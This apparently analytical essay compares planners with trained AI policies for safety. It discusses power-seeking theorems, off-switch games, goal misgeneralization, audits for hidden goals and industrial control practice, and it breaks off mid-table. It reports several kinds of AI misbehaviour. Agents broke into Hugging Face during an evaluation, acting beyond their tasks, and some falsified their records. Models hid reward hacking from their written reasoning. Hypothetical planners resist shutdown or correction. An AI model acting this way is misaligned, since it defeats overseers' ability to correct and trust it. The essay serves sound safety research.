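Suppose an agent can move to state A, state B or an off state, and then stays there forever. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the state worth 3. Each of the six possible orders is a different objective. The off state is worth 3 in two of them, so shutdown is optimal for a third of the objectives. If the agent could choose from 99 states besides the off state, shutdown would be optimal for one objective in a hundred.

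The theorem extends this counting argument to more complicated environments. Any reward function can be turned into others by reassigning its rewards among the states. If the agent could remain in at least two states besides the off state, more of these versions favor avoiding the off state than ending up in it. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the best reward an agent can get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two draws averages 2/3.

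The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and optimal behavior. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent values long-run outcomes, because an agent that values only the next step gains nothing from later options. More power isn't always better. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

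In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory to agents that don't act optimally or see everything. The argument depends on whether changing the objective can redirect the agent towards different outcomes, so making a planner less than optimal isn't enough to avoid its conclusion.

### What the theorem leaves open

One of Thorstad's three objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking control of humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet know when power-seeking disempowers others.

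Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most objectives favor going there. If that is a good prediction, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if it is a poor one because a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether agents will avoid shutdown.

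The remaining objection is that designers don't choose objectives by shuffling rewards among outcomes. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in theory have had the two values swapped, but that was never likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

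Thorstad's objections are strong against using the theorem to predict a catastrophe, but less reassuring about LeCun's design. Thorstad argues that capable systems will understand what people mean, as language models already do when they refuse to infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research. But he concedes that rewards could be badly wrong if people had to formalize them and build them in, which is how LeCun's intrinsic cost works. A planner may predict that people would object to a plan and still choose it if its cost function gives their objection too little weight.

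Other philosophers reach mixed conclusions. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Dmitri Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's desires and options but none towards survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. If an agent that stays on could still bring about everything that would happen after its shutdown, staying on is at least as good for any goal. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and the best kind of power then depends on the goal. An agent that likes most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that likes very few outcomes wants the power to bring those few about. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behavior best for agents that could get nearly absolute power, and poorly for agents surrounded by others of similar strength.

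Engineers who build an explicit planner can put an off switch in a simulation, run the planner with its real objective and see what it does, as in the coffee example. Because they know the objective, they don't have to rely on statistics about random goals. However, the test covers only the ways of avoiding shutdown that the simulation allows.

### A planner that is unsure of its objective

A planner that cares about people may still resist correction. Clark argues that an agent with a correct goal of human welfare would have no reason to kill people, but could still have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it, for example by making itself indispensable or influencing what they want. This applies if the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected.

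Russell's alternative is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) studied a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

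Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −30 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it defers to a human who always decides correctly, the bad action never happens, and deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table adds a human who makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time:

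| Robot's confidence that the action is good (percent) | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The uncertain robot keeps its off switch because it can learn something about what the human wants from the human's decision. This incentive disappears if the human decides at random. In the 80 percent case, deferring to a coin toss would be worth only 1, so the robot would act at once.

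A robot that is certain of its objective never prefers a fallible human's judgment to its own. Sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, for example, that a self-driving car shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off. But the robot in the last row would also bypass a competent adult, even if its certainty was mistaken. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

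Some uncertainty is not enough to make a robot defer. At 99 percent confidence, the robot in the table still bypasses the human who errs 10 percent of the time. As it learns more about what people want, it may become confident enough to stop deferring, and it will stop too early if its initial beliefs ruled out the truth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use.

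The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. For instance, the human may hear an alarm that only the robot knows is false. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that in such cases it can be optimal for the robot to avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Better communication never reduces the best result the two can achieve together, but adding a limited channel can make the robot defer less often.

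*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adds separate terms to the agent's objective, including a penalty for actions that permanently remove future options. Such terms would fit more easily into LeCun's design than uncertainty about the objective would. But the system would still have to recognize which actions remove options, including unusual ones such as locking the door.

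### Correcting an immutable cost

In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that objectives must be updatable because nobody can predict all their consequences. He expected machines to be easier to control than people, since engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. Yet the intrinsic cost in his 2022 paper is immutable, which rules out learning about the objective from human corrections, as an uncertain robot does.

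One way to reconcile LeCun's two positions is to let designers change the cost between versions. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Leventov treats immutability as very slow learning, with people updating the cost cautiously in each new release. To fix an error in a robot already in use, designers would then have to replace its cost module or the whole robot.

A planner that predicts a correction evaluates it with its present cost function. Suppose a faulty joy detector gives a cost of 0 for each day the robot plays its strange film and 1 for each ordinary day. Replacing the detector would end the film. Over 100 days, the planner predicts a cost of 100 if people replace the detector and 0 if they don't. If resisting adds 5 to the cost, it resists. If it plans only one day ahead, replacement adds only 1, so it lets them proceed. Protecting the detector from tampering stops the robot from rewriting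 it, but doesn't stop the robot from hiding the fault or keeping engineers away.

Designers could cancel this incentive by subtracting 100 from the planner's cost whenever they replace the detector. Both futures would then have a cost of 0, and the planner would have no reason to add 5 by resisting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to make agents accept shutdown by adjusting their objectives made them indifferent at best. An indifferent planner wouldn't fight the engineers, but it wouldn't try to keep its off switch working or tell them that the detector was faulty.

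## Are the goals of trained policies harder to see and to change?

Engineers who want to correct a planner know which function to change, even if resisting the change would score better under the planner's current objective. A trained policy has no separate objective for them to change. If it pursues a goal, the same network weights encode both the goal and the skills, and the goal may differ from the one that training rewarded.

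### Goal misgeneralization

Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical agent that might have learned to go to red things instead of doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real agents that made this kind of mistake. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

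In one video game, an agent got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles on the way. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

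A third agent got rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before opening the last chests, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal rather than as a means of opening chests.

The reward was correct in all three cases, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the first mistake. But in a complicated environment, designers may not think of the right features to vary.

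*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to give rare cases more weight in training. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, where an agent that always runs right misses it. The agent's average reward is 9.99 instead of 10, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in that level is 10, so the mistake has a large effect on training that minimizes the worst regret. In simple grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods also need a training environment that can produce the unusual levels.

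A planner with a trained critic can have the same problem. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with a critic that predicted future reward. In the coin game, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 tests, although the critic valued standing at the wall most. The policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall the critic favored. A planner using this critic would have searched for routes to the wall.

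*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's learned reward model is biased, improving its world model's predictions helps the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Plans inside networks without a planner

Some trained policies also plan, although nobody built a planner into them. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

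Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned a box-pushing game by trial and error. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activations and predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box off it. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and replaced those that turned out to be blocked. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before it moved.

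The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations to discourage the short one. When they did this in the last of the network's three main layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of levels, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of levels, respectively.

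Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network builds its plans. They could read the plan from particular channels, which are grids of activations that mirror the board. They also found the weights that extend a path one square at a time. Making these weights 1.4 times as strong enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

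Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the activations that represent the plan don't measure its length. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but reading the reward would not have revealed it.

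These experiments weaken the claim that people can't see or edit what a trained policy is doing, but they also show how much work doing so takes. The network plays one simple game, yet Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of its 96 channels. Most of the edits changed the agent's route, which is easier than changing what it is trying to achieve. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan.

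### The motives of the Hugging Face agents

Nobody has analyzed the inside of a large language model this thoroughly, so investigators usually have to infer its motives from what it does and writes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. The next month, the evaluation organization METR concluded instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents' main motive seemed to have been to learn how the test was scored.

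Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also found a way to falsify their records. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

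The agents' reasoning also casts doubt on LeCun's remark that they were doing exactly what people had asked. METR found that they joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. If they had been planners with a hand-written objective, investigators could have calculated how much each term contributed to that decision.

### Auditing for hidden goals

Researchers can test audits by giving a model a hidden goal and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model that graded it, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and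 the team without them failed.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of a language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been through training to stop it from confessing. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with different tools in addition to ordinary conversation:

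| Additional tool | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many fixed openings for the model's replies | 51.6 |
| Records of an earlier automated audit | 30.9 |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3 |

The last tool misled the investigator because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. Other tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped. Conversation alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model raised this to 8 of 16, but giving the model many pieces of text to continue raised it to 15.

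The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for models that had learned it from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2 percent for models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Real models might be even harder to investigate, because Sheshadri and colleagues added each behavior by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might do better.

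### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and METR relied on this reasoning to infer the agents' motives. The reasoning is useful evidence as long as training doesn't teach a model to leave things out of it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which training made a model less likely to mention its reward hacking. In a small training run, not part of any production model, training put pressure on the written reasoning as well as the answers. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training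 process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded the model was improving. But at the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them. Developers can protect this evidence by not rewarding or penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. That may not be enough if the model can deliberately control its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that the benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when Google released the model.

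### Changing a policy's goals

When developers find a bad goal in a language model, they usually try to change it with more training. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that how well this works depends heavily on the training examples. In experiments at Anthropic with older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

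The first result shows that training can change how a model behaves in situations quite unlike its training examples, but the second shows why developers can't rely on this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Changes to a written objective carry over to new cases more dependably. When Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero, the change applied to every post the system ranked, including posts unlike any it had ranked before. But to correct a learned detector or critic inside a planner, engineers would have to retrain a network and hope that the correction generalized, as with a trained policy.

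### The argument that imitation is safer than search

Some researchers think trained policies are safer even though their goals are harder to see. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a planner with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it has done before, while an amortized system, which learns from solved examples, tends to stay close to those examples.

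If dangerous behavior is very unlikely in an amortized system's training examples, more computation should make the system safer, because it will model those examples more accurately. Designers can shape its behavior by choosing the data as well as the reward. Millidge hopes that such systems could learn a general, fuzzy notion of human values that nobody can write as a formula.

Langosco and colleagues' agents show a weakness in this argument. The agent ran past the coin because it was repeating what had worked in training. Staying close to past behavior is safe only if that behavior suits the new situation. Millidge recognizes misgeneralization as the main risk for amortized systems, but expects them to be safer overall because their abilities are less likely to increase suddenly.

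In a related argument, Byrnes says that a planner, or an agent trained by powerful reinforcement learning, pursues whatever its reward code specifies. If the reward comes when a supervisor presses an "approve" button, the system could get it by being helpful or by threatening the supervisor's family. Byrnes expects such a system to be indifferent to people unless someone works out how to write prosocial terms into the reward code.

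Byrnes thinks language models are milder because they mostly imitate people. They can pick up considerate habits from human writing without anyone defining consideration in code. LeCun also says they emulate people, but he considers this a reason to call them unsafe. People also lie and threaten each other in writing, so imitation alone doesn't guarantee good behavior. But it does give developers many examples of decent behavior to build on, whereas a planner's designers start with an empty cost function.

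One objection to Byrnes is that real planners don't maximize their objectives perfectly and may have many goals. Byrnes answers that such a system can still be indifferent to whether people live or die. This is a good answer about indifference, but indifference isn't always dangerous. Cruise control is indifferent to people too, and engineers can make it safe by limiting what it controls. Byrnes accepts this for today's narrow systems, but expects such limits to fail once planners can carry out creative plans in the real world.

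Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* gives some evidence that imitation shapes how language models behave. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been trained to predict text, trained them to imitate example answers, and skipped the later stages, including reinforcement learning. On tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the versions Google released.

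The researchers don't extend this finding to other companies' models, and warn that it may change in future versions of Gemini. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. The example answers could also come from models already trained with reinforcement learning, in which case imitation would pass on some of its effects.

### When language models become more like planners

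The main objection to relying on imitation is that developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning and let them reason at length. Reinforcement learning rewards any method that gets a good result, including ones no person demonstrated. Long reasoning lets a model propose an approach, check it and try another. Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers still explains only a small part of what language models do, but that it probably makes them more ruthless.

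Millidge also considers whether training an amortized system could produce a planner inside it. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for an extended search. But the model can use earlier tokens when it computes later ones, so a search could run across many tokens. The model might also encode information in the text that people wouldn't notice.

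The Sokoban results make this more plausible. The network repeats its computation three times before each move and carries information from one move to the next, so its design suits the kind of search Millidge describes. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network without this repetition, so planning may not require a special design. But these are small networks playing one game, and the results don't show that language models contain a similar search.

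A language model that did learn to search in this way could, like a planner, find harmful methods that nobody had demonstrated, and like other trained policies, it would have no written objective for people to inspect. It is hard to tell how close current agents are to this. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident was an internal system that OpenAI called "highly persistent", but METR's investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate how training and deployment produce the motives behind such behavior.

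## What does the industrial record of model predictive control show?

Oil refineries have run explicit planners since the 1970s, so engineers have far more experience with model predictive control than with learned planners or AI agents. Their experience is good evidence that a planner can follow a written objective profitably for years if people maintain it. It is weaker evidence about safety, because plants rely on separate shutdown systems to prevent explosions.

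### How refineries adopted it

Two groups developed model predictive control independently. Engineers at Shell Oil first used their version, Dynamic Matrix Control, in 1973. Jacques Richalet and colleagues presented theirs, IDCOM, in 1976, with applications to a refinery's distillation column, a power-plant steam generator and a plastics plant. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) lists reported gains of $150,000 a year for the refinery column and $220,000 for the plastics plant.

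Control theorists already had a method for optimal control, but it generally ignored limits on temperatures, pressures and valves. A refinery unit often makes the most money right at those limits. Suppose a product may contain at most 5 percent of an impurity, and removing the impurity takes energy. If the level varies by 2 percentage points either way, the plant has to aim for 3 percent. A controller that halves the variation lets it aim for 4 percent. An industrial planner therefore deliberately keeps the plant close to its limits, so any weakness in how it handles them affects daily operation.

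In 1983 Shell's engineers described a version of model predictive control that included the limits in the optimization problem, but it had no clear way to handle cases where no plan could meet them all. Soft limits were not fully satisfactory either, because how far the controller would break each one depended on the weights. Later products ranked the limits and dropped the least important first. Some also replaced the single objective with two steps, first bringing the plant's outputs as close as possible to their targets and then using any remaining freedom to choose better input settings.

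Qin and Badgwell explain that engineers found it increasingly difficult to express their requirements as one set of weights. These engineers could read every term in the objective and knew their plants well. Weighing guardrails against every task a general-purpose robot might receive is a harder problem.

By 1999, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control, over twice as many as in a survey about five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 percent of those whose industry was known. The count excludes controllers that companies built for themselves, and one "application" could cover anything from a single variable to an entire chemical plant.

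More recent survey figures measure opinion instead of installations. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a March 2018 survey answered by 66 of the 77 members of the International Federation of Automatic Control's industry committee. Sixty-two percent said model predictive control already had a high impact in practice, and 85 percent expected it to have a high impact in future. The figures for PID control were 91 and 78 percent. A PID controller is a simple feedback loop that responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

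According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID loops still dominate most process control because they work reasonably well and rarely need a model of the process. Skogestad (2023) disputes that model predictive control can solve every control problem, and defends established combinations of simpler elements.

### The layers of a plant

In a typical plant, the planner is one layer among several. The timings below come from Qin and Badgwell:

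| Layer | How often it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimizer | Every day | Chooses the most profitable steady settings for each unit |
| Local optimizer | Every hour | Refines those settings for one unit |
| Model predictive controller | Every minute | Moves the unit towards the settings while respecting its limits |
| PID loops | Every second | Adjust valves to hold each flow, temperature, pressure or level |
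| Safety shutdown system | When a measurement crosses a danger threshold | Closes valves or stops equipment |

Each optimizer or controller passes targets to the layer below, much as in LeCun's hierarchy of planners. But in a plant, engineers decide in advance which quantities each layer may set and put hard limits on the settings. If an operator switches the model predictive controller off, the PID loops keep running and the operator chooses their targets by hand. One widely sold controller switched itself off when its plan would end too far from the economic targets.

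### Why safety functions stay outside the optimizer

The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety systems in industries such as refining and chemicals. Its 2003 edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), requires the ordinary control system either to be independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system or to be built to the safety standard too.

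The accompanying guidance, also from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2003), gives an example in which a single sensor measures the liquid level for both the controller and the shutdown system. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to let in more liquid. The shutdown system gets the same low reading, so it does nothing as the level rises.

A guardrail cost inside a planner has the same weakness. The task term and the guardrail term both score states that the same perception module estimated and the same world model predicted. If the soup-carrying robot's perception misses a child, the planner takes the direct path and the guardrail term adds no cost. Giving that term a larger weight or replacing it with a hard constraint would not help, but a separate proximity sensor that cuts power to the motors might.

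The standard also limits how much protection a company can claim from ordinary control. Suppose a vessel would rupture once in 10 years without protection, and the company wants to reduce this to once in 10,000 years, a factor of 1,000. It may credit ordinary control with a factor of less than 10, so other layers must supply a factor of more than 100. The company may credit a dedicated safety function with a much larger factor, up to 100,000 in the most demanding class, but only if it shows that the function is reliable enough.

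Separation also simplifies maintenance. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) notes that engineers generally change ordinary control systems far more often than safety systems. If the two are separate, engineers can retune the controller without revalidating the safety system. A guardrail inside the objective lacks this protection because editing the task terms can stop it from holding.

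Plants don't always fully separate control from safety. The 2003 standard allows the two to share some devices if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The 61508 Association describes a growing number of systems in which control and safety have separate processors but share a network, and sometimes an engineer's workstation. Systems that run both on the same processor were still rare. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later, revised edition of the standard.

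A shutdown system protects only against hazards for which engineers have specified a measurement that reveals the hazard, a threshold and a safe state. When the pressure in a reactor gets too high, for example, the system closes the inlet valves, and the plant normally stays shut down until someone resets it. A robot could have similar protection against hitting people, but it is much harder to see what measurement would reveal a failure of empathy, or what the safe state would be after an assistant has given harmful advice.

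### Models that drift and targets that jump

A controller's model describes the plant as it was during testing. Its predictions get worse as deposits build up in heat exchangers and as raw materials and production rates change. The controller may then react too strongly, too weakly or at the wrong time.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, from 2006, describes what typically happens after installation:

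| Support the controller receives | Share of controllers (percent) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 25 | Fails within months |
| Inadequate support, no monitoring | 40 | Fails within about three years |
| Good support, no monitoring | 25 | Keeps working, with smaller benefits |
| Adequate support and online monitoring | 10 | Benefits increase |

Failure here means the controller stops being useful, not that it causes an accident. The article is the first of a pair, and the second presents monitoring software, so the figures may make neglect look worse than it was. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) says companies turn off about 65 percent of advanced control projects in the second and third years if they don't maintain the models regularly. But it cites the 2006 article, whose first two rows add to 65 percent, so the two figures probably aren't independent.

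Other figures in the 2006 article are better. Advanced controllers were running 86 percent of the time in a survey that Shell reported and 77 percent of the time in a study of ethylene plants. But a running controller may achieve little if operators have restricted what it can do.

Economic targets can also jump when profit margins change slightly. Many controllers choose these targets with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits. The best solution usually lies at a corner where several limits meet. Suppose a unit can make 100 tonnes a day in total of products A and B, but no more than 80 of either. If the margin is $10 a tonne on A and $9.90 on B, the best plan is 80 tonnes of A and 20 of B. If B's margin rises about 2 percent, to $10.10, the best plan becomes 20 tonnes of A and 80 of B.

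A quadratic term in the objective makes the target move gradually as prices change. Subtracting 0.005(*A*² + *B*²) from the profit gives a target of 55 tonnes of A and 45 of B before the price change, and 45 of A and 55 of B after it. Before the change, the quadratic term costs the plant $2.50 of a possible $998 a day. Both objectives are easy to read, but few readers would guess from the linear one how sharply the plant would respond to a small change in price.

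The controller's behaviour also changes when different limits become active. Suppose a plant can no longer sell everything it can make, so its managers switch from maximizing output to minimizing costs. The plant then runs up against different limits, and the controller may perform badly because nobody tested it under those conditions.

### Operators who restrict or switch off the controller

On most sites, operators can switch off an advanced controller or change its limits. *Switching off* describes an oil refinery optimizer that had been off for quite a while when Boder, a consultant with 39 years in industry, investigated it. The operators had gradually narrowed the permitted ranges of most flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimizer had almost nothing left to adjust. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

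Operators sometimes have good reasons to change the controller's limits. The engineers may have left out a limit that matters, the model may be wrong, or nobody may have trained the operators on that shift. A few sites prevent operators from changing most limits. This stops them from gradually disabling the controller, but it also stops good operators from using what they know about the plant.

Operators can mistake even correct behaviour by a model predictive controller for a fault. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a paper machine in which two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. With two separate feedback loops, the first reading returns to its target and the second stays off target. The model predictive controller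 lets the first reading fall below its target so that the second can get closer to its own. An operator who is used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted.

If a trade-off between two readings can confuse a trained operator, an ordinary user is unlikely to follow a trade-off among dozens of terms. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values and highlighting the limits that explain the controller's actions. They also warn of the opposite problem, in which operators leave everything to the controller and blame it for whatever goes wrong.

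Other kinds of automated controller that replace the planner still need operators' trust. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) reports an operator-rejection rate of 23 percent at one polymer plant over six months, in an evaluation of 15 control policies. In an early deployment, the automated settings went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and the plant fell back on PID control without interrupting production.

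### The upkeep a planner needs

Diagnosing a fault in a large controller can take days or weeks, because the controller may contain hundreds of models and depends on every sensor, valve and PID loop beneath it. In a Japanese survey that Forbes and colleagues cite, 33 percent of users said that responding to declining performance was a major problem. Researchers are trying to automate some of this work. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) presents a scheme in which signs of poor performance trigger different kinds of updates to the controller.

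Machine learning makes complicated processes easier to model, but the models still need upkeep. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) warns that a controller may lose its guarantee of recursive feasibility when its learned model is applied to unfamiliar cases.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a rare estimate of the labour needed to deploy model predictive control. A doctoral student spent about 190 working days on a first deployment for home heating and cooling. About 40 of those days went to work that another deployment would also need: 20 for fitting models, 10 for tuning and 10 for maintenance. The reinforcement-learning controller reused much of the infrastructure, so the trial doesn't show which method takes less work overall.

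Samad and colleagues explain that a refinery can afford this upkeep because a chemical reactor may produce tens of millions of dollars' worth of goods a year, which makes an on-site engineer a small expense. A carmaker sells many thousands of identical controllers and may have to recall the cars to change them, so it must do much more of its testing before the sale.

### Cooling data centres

Google has used run-time optimization to cool its data centres. In 2018 Nevena Lazic and colleagues described a model predictive controller that set fan speeds and water flow on a server floor. They fitted a linear model to data from a few hours of cautious experiments. The controller kept temperatures and airflow within limits at a lower cost than the existing PID controllers.

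In the same year, Google and DeepMind announced a system that controlled cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible settings, and the system chose settings that would save energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions before carrying them out, and operators could take over at any time. In 2022 a team from the two companies reported that reinforcement learning had cut energy use by about 9 percent at one commercial site and 13 percent at another.

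These projects show that a planner with a learned model can do useful work in a real facility. They also kept the layered control design used in chemical plants, in which a separate system checks instructions from the planner and can run the equipment without it.

### Electricity markets with published penalties

Many electricity markets solve an optimization problem every five minutes to decide how much each power station should generate. The software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading the transmission lines. Some grid operators, including California's, plan several intervals ahead but commit only to the first, as a model predictive controller does.

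Sometimes no affordable plan meets every limit, so grid operators publish penalty prices for breaking them. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, has used a default of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for transmission limits, so its software allows a line to be overloaded if relieving it would cost more than that. Australia's market operator sets lower penalties for less important limits, so that its software breaks those first.

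This is probably the closest existing example of the guardrail weights that LeCun's design would need. Anyone can look up the penalty price for exceeding a limit, and the operator can change it without retraining anything. The trade-off is easier to set because both sides are in dollars per megawatt-hour, whereas there is no agreed unit for comparing spilled soup with a frightened child. Grid operators also don't depend on the penalty to protect the equipment, because their staff can intervene and separate protective relays can disconnect a line when a fault occurs.

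### Which conditions carry over to robots and assistants?

Engineers using model predictive control in industry could list every variable in advance and test how each one responded. This explains the method's record better than known physics or a small number of variables, the reasons people often give. Most industrial controllers use models that engineers fitted to test data instead of deriving them from physics. The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey, at a plant that makes olefins (raw materials for plastics), handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

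Mathematical proofs don't explain the record either, because none of the products in the survey made full use of the theory that guarantees stability. Practitioners didn't consider stability a serious problem. They tested each controller in simulation, compared its predictions with the real plant's behavior before letting it control the plant, and adjusted it after switching it on.

The table compares a process plant with a robot and an assistant that are meant to handle almost any task:

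| Condition | Process plant | General-purpose robot | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
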